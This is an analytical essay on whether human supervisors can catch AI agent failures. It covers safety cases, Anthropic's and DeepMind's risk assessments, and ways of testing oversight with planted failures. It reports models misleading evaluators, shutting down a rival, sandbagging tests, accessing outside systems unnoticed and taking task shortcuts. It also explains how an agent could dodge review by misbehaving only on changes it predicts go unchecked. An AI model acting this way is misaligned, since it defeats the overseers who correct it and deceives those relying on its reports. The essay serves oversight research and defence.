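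Their best evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents on ordinary lab tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Instead, it picked one fly with plenty of data and used it to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

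This silent failure is harder to catch than those in *Looks Fine to Me*, because no test of the answer on that data would have exposed it. It would cause problems with the next set of flies if the chosen set happened to be unusual. Even a supervisor who interpreted the output perfectly, as envisaged in Article 14, would have approved it.

In another task from the same laboratory, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher checked the work by plotting the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This kind of check catches many errors that nobody listed in advance, but it can miss others. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooks this when it moves data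 between them can shift every label by one frame while the plot still looks plausible.

Passi and Singh want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the burden of oversight. They say builders should make it easier to trace a result back to the work behind it, and deployers should assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise for it. They also call for access to incident records and for independent review. These proposals are sensible, but the fieldwork illustrates them more than it tests them, and it includes no count of how many failures supervisors catch under better conditions. The report agrees with the papers by Mitchell and colleagues and by Dhanorkar and colleagues, but Passi worked on all three, so the agreement is not fully independent.

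### Rules that would require proof

None of these critics wants to remove people from the loop. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

The opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, suggested something similar for Europe. It described an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's bad recommendations, even after an explanation of how it worked and several rounds of practice. The piece argued that the Act should acknowledge that oversight cannot always work, and should require randomised controlled trials of oversight as part of the checks that high-risk systems must already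 pass. It also said that if supervisors could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in that form.

The rules would be much easier to defend if they required developers to test their oversight arrangements in trials. A developer who failed the trial would have to improve the arrangement or stop claiming credit for human recovery, as an aircraft maker should when pilots do not respond as assumed. Trials cost money, but for some systems they would probably show that no affordable arrangement works, which is a reason to run them before deployment. The final version of Article 14 did not include this requirement.

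Politicians tend to express the aim more broadly. In November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. Such an agreement could protect people's authority to intervene, which is part of premise 5, but it could not by itself make anyone notice a failure.

### DeepMind's argument from ordinary employees

AI developers have begun writing safety cases for their own models, and these can depend on supervisors as heavily as the law does. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was meant to show that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Simplified, the argument went like this:

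1. Under ordinary company oversight, only employees who are exceptionally good at hiding what they do can cause severe harm.
2. A scheming model under comparable oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It would also need situational awareness, which here means knowing enough about itself and its setting to exploit them.
3. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

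Therefore it could not cause severe harm by scheming.

The argument depends on the supervisors as well as the model, because the quality of their oversight determines how much stealth a model needs to get past it. If ordinary oversight is weaker than step 1 assumes, a model needs less stealth, and a poor score on a test of exceptional stealth no longer shows that the model is safe.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who together put in about four months of work. DeepMind had labelled its evidence for step 1 "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling, case studies or data, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging a company. They concluded that DeepMind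 had asserted the human baseline without demonstrating it.

The reviewers also offered counterexamples. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The update got through the ordinary controls without anyone hiding anything. Their other examples are Knight Capital and Société Générale, the French bank that lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 through one trader's unauthorised positions.

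DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Knight Capital's loss falls below that threshold. Société Générale's exceeds it, but its trader went to some trouble to conceal the positions, so the case shows that an employee can cause severe harm under ordinary oversight, not that this takes little stealth. CrowdStrike is the strongest of the three cases. DeepMind could object that it was an accident and that step 1 is about sabotage, but if a harmful change can pass the usual checks undisguised, a saboteur of modest skill could presumably submit the same change and call it a mistake.

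Even a sound baseline for employees might not carry over to AI. A model can act faster than a person and in many places at once, its copies share the same weaknesses, and it can produce more work than anyone has time to review. DeepMind had itself listed several of these objections, as well as the commercial temptation to supervise AI less closely than staff, but had not resolved them. In one of its own tests, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without detection. The tests also mainly covered the model on its own, although an agent's tools, memory and permissions can supply some of the stealth and awareness the model lacks.

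The reviewers thanked DeepMind for publishing the safety case, called it unusually explicit about its weak points, and described its gaps as typical of the field. They could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it as research, and they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was research, the gaps are more forgivable. They suggested adding evidence of how well reviewers and monitors perform in realistic conditions against a system that is trying to get past them, and evidence that one layer of oversight does not fail whenever another does.

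### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's own assessment gives less weight to employees. Its *Risk Report* (August 14, 2026) attached a degree of confidence to each of a series of claims about misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. The report considered catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if it came from misalignment that Anthropic already knew about, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It considered mitigation only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment was both unknown and pervasive.

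So Anthropic was least sure of recovering from the failures it was least prepared for, as the argument about shared blind spots would predict. It was reassured mainly by its judgement that severe misalignment of this kind was "very unlikely" to exist. In the formula for expected harm, it was relying on a low *f* rather than a high *r*, which it could not vouch for.

The report also raised the company's overall rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. It had just learned that its models had been accessing the systems of outside organisations, in one case for about three months before anyone noticed. A Japanese article, ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, puts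 more weight on how Claude Mythos 5 behaved in tests designed to bring out its worst tendencies. The model misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a rival when several agents competed in a shared workspace.

Most of the safeguards that the report lists are automatic, such as monitors that go through records afterwards, sealed environments and classifiers that block an action before it runs, so much of the credit for recovery moves from people to machines. Somebody still has to check that these safeguards work, and outsiders have had limited means to do so. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the terms on which METR, an outside evaluation organisation, carried out its review. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted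 what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. But a reviewer who sees only the report can test its reasoning and has to take the monitors' performance largely on trust. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators.

### When the system knows more than its supervisor

In most of the failures so far, supervisors did not look, lacked information or ran out of time. Any of the programmers who missed the ignored refunds could have understood the mistake if someone had pointed it out. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, worry about work that supervisors could not judge even with unlimited time. Bainbridge saw an early version of this problem in operators who had to check a machine that did the job better than they could.

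Scalable oversight is the search for ways people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Many proposals depend on the hope that checking work is easier than doing it. For example, a second model might criticise the first one's work, so the person only has to decide whether each criticism is right. In debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, which helps if a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Neither scheme helps much if the assisting models share the supervised model's blind spots or have poor judgement.

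Anthropic's August risk report included a review by Claude. Such a review could well find errors, but Claude belongs to the same family of models that the report assesses, so it would be unwise to give its review as much weight as an outside expert's opinion.

### Failures that a system hides

A system that conceals its failures might choose when to fail, unlike an aquarium agent that guesses a ticket price. In the covariance formula for shared blind spots, how hard each failure mode is for supervisors to catch does not depend on what the system is trying to do. But if the system can work out what a supervisor checks, it can fail where the supervisor does not check, and then the chance of a miss depends on the supervisor's routine.

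Suppose a supervisor reads one in five of an agent's changes and recognises every bad one they read. If bad changes occur at random, the supervisor catches 20% of them. But if the agent can tell which changes the supervisor will read, and misbehaves only in the others, the supervisor catches none. The supervisor would still catch none after reading nine in ten changes, as long as the agent could tell which ones they would skip.

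If the supervisor chooses which 20% of changes to review at random, in a way the agent can't foresee, each bad change again has a 20% chance of being reviewed. This also makes repeated misbehaviour risky, since the chance of catching at least one of ten bad changes is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If the supervisor recognises only half of the bad changes they read, it is still about 65%. Random review protects much better against many small harms than against one large one, which has only a 20% chance of being caught, or 10% at the lower recognition rate.

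Some evidence suggests that models conceal things, though mostly from tests. An earlier Anthropic risk document mentions "active obfuscation in rare cases" by previous versions of a model, and ITmedia reports that Mythos 5 hid undesirable behaviour from an assessment. A failure can also escape detection when the model is not trying to hide it. In the worst of the July incidents, a model's mistaken reasoning misled the monitor.

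Concealment also undermines the tests that come before supervision. Barrett and colleagues pointed out that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Such a model might fail the stealth tests on purpose. The safety case would then rely on supervisors because the model appeared unable to deceive them, based on test results that the model had manipulated.

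DeepMind's argument from inability still makes sense, because supervisors have a far easier job when a model cannot hide its failures. But the argument holds only for a limited time. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Barrett and colleagues note that developers are working to improve some of the abilities that the safety case depends on models lacking, because a model is more useful when it is aware of its surroundings. They recommend that every safety case specify how long it holds and what would invalidate it, such as a new model or a change in how people use it. The same time limit ought to apply to any credit the safety case gives for human recovery, since the rate at which supervisors catch one model's failures may not hold for a more capable successor.

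## How to test supervisors against failures they have not been told about

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking an oversight arrangement. Auditors can work through a checklist, asking for example whether there is a stop button and whether supervisors know that people tend to over-trust AI. Researchers can instead have supervisors watch a system for a set time and check whether the supervisors spot its errors, step in when they should and override it correctly.

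Checklists are inexpensive, but they can't show whether supervisors improve outcomes. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could have passed a checklist, yet most of them approved a dangerous command. The EU's data protection watchdog, EDPS (2025), counts human oversight as effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

### Running the test

The experiments and accidents described so far suggest most of what a proper test would involve.

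1. Describe the arrangement: who supervises, what they can see and do, how many systems they watch and what other work they have. Gaube and colleagues have published a template for this. Filling it in for a hiring system exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a decision to the other.
2. Decide in advance what result would justify the credit. Langer and colleagues warn that in hindsight an organisation could defend any arrangement as the best possible one.
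3. Test the system and its supervisors together, with the permissions they will have in real use. Wang and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks for agents hold the user's role fixed, so they can't show whether a user could have stopped the agent.
4. Pick supervisors at random from the people who do the job, and test them during ordinary shifts. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners under high workload were already detecting fewer prohibited items after ten minutes. Volunteers who have set aside an afternoon will probably do better than people at work.
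5. Plant failures about as rarely as real ones occur, without warning. Supervisors should know that the organisation runs tests, but not when or on what. If half of the outputs are wrong, the test will hide people's tendency to miss rare things.
6. Reproduce the cause of each failure, so that the supervisor meets everything that comes with it. Boeing moved the stabiliser in its simulator but left out the alarms. With an AI agent, the test should include the agent's own account of events, which may be as wrong as the Replit agent's claim that a rollback was impossible.
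7. Leave most of the work correct, and count how often supervisors reject it. The Parliament Magazine's opinion piece wanted tests of whether people can use an algorithm's good advice as well as correct its bad advice.
8. For each planted failure, record how far the supervisor got and how long each step took.

| Step | What to record | Where to look if most supervisors fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Time from the first visible sign to the first reaction | Displays, alarms, the volume of work |
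| Understood | Whether the diagnosis fits the failure | Training, access to independent records |
| Acted | Whether the supervisor used a control, and which one | Authority, permissions, the controls themselves |
| Harm limited | How much of the damage still happened | Backups, undo windows, automatic stops |

Judging whether somebody understood a failure takes care. Dissanayake and colleagues report that two researchers on *Looks Fine to Me* agreed 75% of the time when they separately classified a sample of what participants had asked and tested. The last row of the table matters most, because supervisors can limit harm without understanding the failure, as the Allegheny County call screeners did.

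Supervisors can also cause harm by overriding good work. An evaluator can check for this by running similar cases without supervisors, in a copy of the system where nothing is at stake, and comparing the total harm. The most demanding standard, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy, is that people and the AI together do better than either would alone.

### Withholding whole types of failure

If supervisors have trained on a failure, a test with that failure measures their training. To learn how they would handle an unanticipated failure, the evaluator has to keep whole types of failure out of the supervisors' courses, manuals and briefings, and away from the people who design their alarms.

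Even a small change from the training material can lower performance. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had 16 young adults search X-ray images of cluttered bags for knives. Each person practised on the same four knives for four sessions, and their average detection rate rose from 71% to 80%. In a fifth session with four different knives, it fell to 76%. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the new knives as often as the old ones but were worse at recognising them.

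A stricter test withholds a whole category, because a new knife still looks something like the knives people trained on. *Preparing for Novelty with Diverse Training* (Brunstein and Gonzalez, 2010) trained 72 people to spot threats in luggage and then tested everyone on tools, which only a control group had practised on. The best preparation for new threats was to train on several categories with only a few items in each. An organisation can therefore also use withheld types to find out which training helps with the unexpected. This has limits, since the paper cites an earlier experiment in which practice on one category did not help with an unrelated one.

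Evaluators should treat two failures as different types if preparing supervisors for one would not help them with the other. The number of types matters more than the number of trials. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the catch rate depended heavily on the defect, so testing a thousand more programmers on the same six defects would mostly have made the catch-rate estimates for those six more precise.

Statisticians have a formula for how much repeated trials are worth. Suppose supervisors meet each of *k* types *m* times. Let ρ measure how much the type decides the result, from 0 if it makes no difference to 1 if everyone catches it or everyone misses it. Then

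effective number of trials = *k* × *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

If ρ, the correlation between trials of the same failure type, is 0.2 and 40 supervisors each meet the same five types, the 200 trials give about as much information as 23 independent ones. If the 200 trials instead cover 40 types with five trials each, they give as much as about 111. At this ρ, five types can never give more information than 25 independent trials, however many people take part. When ρ is 1, the effective number of trials is the number of types. Nobody knows ρ beforehand, so the cautious choice is to use the number of types as the sample size.

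The simplest design gives each withheld type of failure to one randomly chosen supervisor. By the same calculation as for the car makers' 20 drivers, supervisors would have to recover from all 29 of 29 withheld types to show a 90% recovery rate with 95% confidence. If each supervisor checks 100 outputs a day and one in 500 contains a planted failure, 29 supervisors could finish in a working week while doing their normal jobs. The difficult part is finding 29 failures that really differ from each other and from everything in the training course.

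### Where withheld failures can come from

An organisation needs a steady supply of failure types that supervisors have not been told about, because each type can be used for only one round of testing. Once supervisors have encountered and discussed a type, it belongs in the training course.

One way to find failures that testing missed is to ask people who neither built nor tested the system. They are most useful if they know things the testers don't. For an agent that pays invoices, an accountant will think of failures that a programmer would not. The evaluator can then drop any failures that the existing tests already cover.

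Past incidents are another source of test failures. The collection by Wang and colleagues includes a login check, written by the coding agent Lovable, that let in the people it should have blocked and ended up in more than 170 apps before anyone noticed. A Claude agent running a vending business gave in to customers over three weeks, handing out free goods and cutting prices to zero, until the business went broke. An attacker used a trading agent's dashboard to queue instructions that nobody saw until about $106,200 had left the account. Knowing how to handle one of these failures would give supervisors little idea how to handle the other two. Incident reports often leave out what the user could see at the time, so evaluators may have to guess. Supervisors may also have read about the best-known incidents.

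The most valuable test cases are probably faults discovered only after release, because the testers are known to have missed them. An evaluator can take the system as it was at release, train new recruits with the materials available then, and see whether they catch the faults the company has since discovered. This sample is biased towards failures that somebody noticed. Including faults found only in a later search of the records, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, helps correct for that, because no user or victim had reported them.

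### Telling failures from normal work

A supervisor who rejects everything will catch every failure, so the catch rate means little on its own. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell errors from normal output) from response bias (how readily they report an error, given the evidence they have). The catch rate depends on both. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either. The theory also applies to detecting unfair outputs, but the evaluator first has to choose a standard of fairness.

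Both measures can be worked out from the catch rate and the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the supervisor rejects. The function *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1.

sensitivity = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

A higher bias means more reluctance to raise an alarm. Here are two invented supervisors, each checking 10,000 outputs that contain ten failures.

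| | Reluctant supervisor | Ready supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Bias | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Failures caught | 6 | 8 |
| Correct outputs rejected | About 500 | About 1,500 |

The two supervisors are equally good at telling failures from normal work, but the one readier to raise an alarm catches two more failures and raises about a thousand more false alarms. Few employers or supervisors would put up with that for long. A reluctant supervisor may need a quicker way to raise doubts, or a manager who doesn't mind false alarms, while one who struggles to tell failures from normal work needs better information or training. When failures are rare, people mostly become more reluctant to raise an alarm rather than worse at recognizing them, so a test with too many failures can measure supervisors' ability correctly and still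 overstate their catch rate.

The choice of formula can change how supervisors compare. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, cite studies suggesting that a different measure, which gives false alarms less weight, is more valid for this kind of search. By that measure, the ready supervisor scores about 1.8 and the reluctant one about 1.5. Evaluators should publish both raw rates so that others can redo the calculation.

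### Fictional threats in real baggage

Airports already test security screeners by planting fake threats during real work. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the inserted image. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

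*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, provides the best evidence on what this achieves. It analyses about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 images were enough to measure a screener's skill with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was luck. That is enough for comparing groups, but decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for more training, call for at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. A screener saw about 345 in half a year. Someone who supervises an AI agent and meets five planted failures a year would see far too few, so for AI these tests can measure how well supervision works overall but shouldn't be used to rank employees.

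They then compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. Those whose score on fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, which is roughly the difference between 79% and 85%. But screeners caught a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener will find 90% of real weapons. An airport can still use the scores to track whether its screeners are improving, but an assessor can't use them to grant recovery credit, because the credit depends on the actual rate.

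The average score also rose over the four years to near the maximum. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned the images, but Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% of the images every year. The researchers also had no usable false alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. Nearly all the images belonged to categories that screeners train on, so the programme measures how well they find anticipated threats.

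Planting many failures lets an organisation compare working arrangements. CASRA (2024) compared screeners at the checkpoint with those in a quieter setting, using 669,168 decisions that 1,706 screeners made on fictional threats. A company could compare two designs of approval prompt in the same way, by occasionally replacing a real command with a dangerous one that the software never runs.

### What a recovery credit does to a risk estimate

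Suppose, for illustration, that testers run a system 10,000 times and see no severe failure. They can say with 95% confidence that severe failures happen in no more than about 3 runs in 10,000, provided the test runs resemble real use. How much of that risk remains after supervisors step in depends on the recovery credit.

| Recovery credit | Basis for it | Upper bound on unrecovered severe failures | Per million runs |
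|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 27% | The earlier illustration of shared blind spots | 2.2 in 10,000 | 219 |
| 72% | Supervisors recovered from 18 of 20 withheld types | 8.5 in 100,000 | 85 |
| 90% | Assumed | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |

With 18 successes out of 20, the lowest true success rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is 72%. If an assessor assumes that supervisors catch 90% of failures when they would really catch 27%, the remaining risk is about seven times the estimate.

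Assessors should report the risk both with and without the credit for human recovery. The figure without it stays valid if the company halves the number of supervisors or gives them twice as much to watch, and comparing the two shows how much the estimate depends on people. In this example, reaching 3 in 100,000 by testing alone would take 100,000 clean runs. Assuming a 90% recovery rate replaces 90,000 of those runs, so assessors should also state the evidence for that rate.

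### Objections to planted failures

Testers can plant only failures that somebody has imagined or discovered, so no test can sample the failures that nobody has thought of. Withholding some types of failure from supervisors partly solves this problem, because supervisors who have never heard of a failure are in the same position whether or not the evaluator knows about it. Using faults found after release helps further, since the original testers missed them. But the measured catch rate probably still overstates how often supervisors would catch failures that nobody has found yet, and there is no way to work out by how much.

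Supervisors may also recognise the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate a sample of fictional threats, and the screeners judged that 34% showed visible artefacts, an unrealistic scenario or both. In *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (2025), the same researchers found artefacts in about one image in six, with only a small effect on detection. Placing the threats in moderately complex bags reduced the artefacts. The problem looks solvable for AI agents too, since an evaluator can replay a real agent failure with its original record.

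Supervisors who can't recognise the tests may still expect them and be more watchful. In a one-off test this inflates the catch rate, though the evaluator can limit the effect by counting only each person's first planted failure. In a permanent programme the extra watchfulness is a benefit. Airports use fictional threats partly to make threats less rare, so that screeners keep looking for them. But the benefit lasts only as long as the programme does. Immediate feedback can also mislead a screener, who may learn that a suspicious bag contains no fictional threat and wrongly conclude that it contains no threat at all. For this reason, Buser and colleagues want airports to keep running covert tests as well.

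Cost is a more practical objection. Langer and colleagues note that such studies take expertise in psychology and experimental methods, and that results from one setting may not apply in another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the studies, for example after each system update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest testing only where a checklist gives no clear answer. But a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong, so it seems better to use it only to reject arrangements, such as one without a working stop button, before spending money on a test.

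Disproving a recovery credit also takes much less testing than proving it. If supervisors recovered from 90% of failures, they would miss five or more of the first ten withheld types only about once in 600 tests. An evaluator who sees that many misses can stop a third of the way through the full test.

The risk of live testing is harder to remove. A planted defect might slip into a finished product, and a supervisor who is busy with a planted failure might miss a real one. Evaluators can keep a record of everything they plant, make sure planted commands never run, and move the most dangerous failures to a simulator or a copy of the system. These precautions make the test a little less like real work, and no design avoids that trade-off completely.

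### Designing for supervisors who may not recover

If the test shows that supervisors seldom recover, or if nobody can afford to run it, the designer should treat the risk estimate that doesn't count on supervisors to recover as the real risk, and reduce it by other means. An engineer can check most of those means without recruiting supervisors.

Narrower permissions are usually the easiest safeguard to add. An agent working in a staging environment needs a token that reaches only staging. An engineer can check this by using the agent's credentials to try to delete a live database, which should fail. Users also need ways to restrict an agent without switching it off. According to Wang and colleagues, the design company Figma had to disable a whole feature that kept reproducing Apple's weather app because the company had no narrower way to constrain it.

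Making actions reversible means keeping whatever is needed to undo them where the agent can't reach it. A tester can check this by deleting something on purpose and timing how long it takes to restore.

Enforced delays postpone a destructive action before it takes effect. Evaluators can use the timing data from an evaluation to choose the length. If nearly all the supervisors who recovered did so within 20 minutes, a 30-minute delay would give most of them enough time. But a delay helps only if something draws attention to the pending action, such as a message that someone will read, unlike the warning emails at Knight Capital.

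Automatic stops don't need anybody's attention. A rule that pauses an agent after it has deleted 100 files would have paused the alleged deletion of 48,218 files after the first 0.2%. The stop has to work outside the agent and leave things in a safe state. Waymo's cars did not leave things in a safe state when they halted in the streets of San Francisco.

The organisation must also be able to keep working when the system stops. Staff can rehearse this by switching the system off for a shift, at a time chosen by a named person, and measuring how long they take to get the work going acceptably without it. If they need two hours and the work can wait only 30 minutes, the organisation must either practise more or have people do part of the job all the time. Regular rehearsals also give newcomers practice at the task.

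Measures such as permissions and delays do little about silent defects in the work itself, such as the billing function that ignored refunds, because the agent is allowed to write the code and the code looks fine. The designer can instead check the work against a different source, for example by comparing each month's bills with the bank's record of payments and refunds. If no such source exists and a mistake would be serious, someone has to do the task independently and compare the answers.
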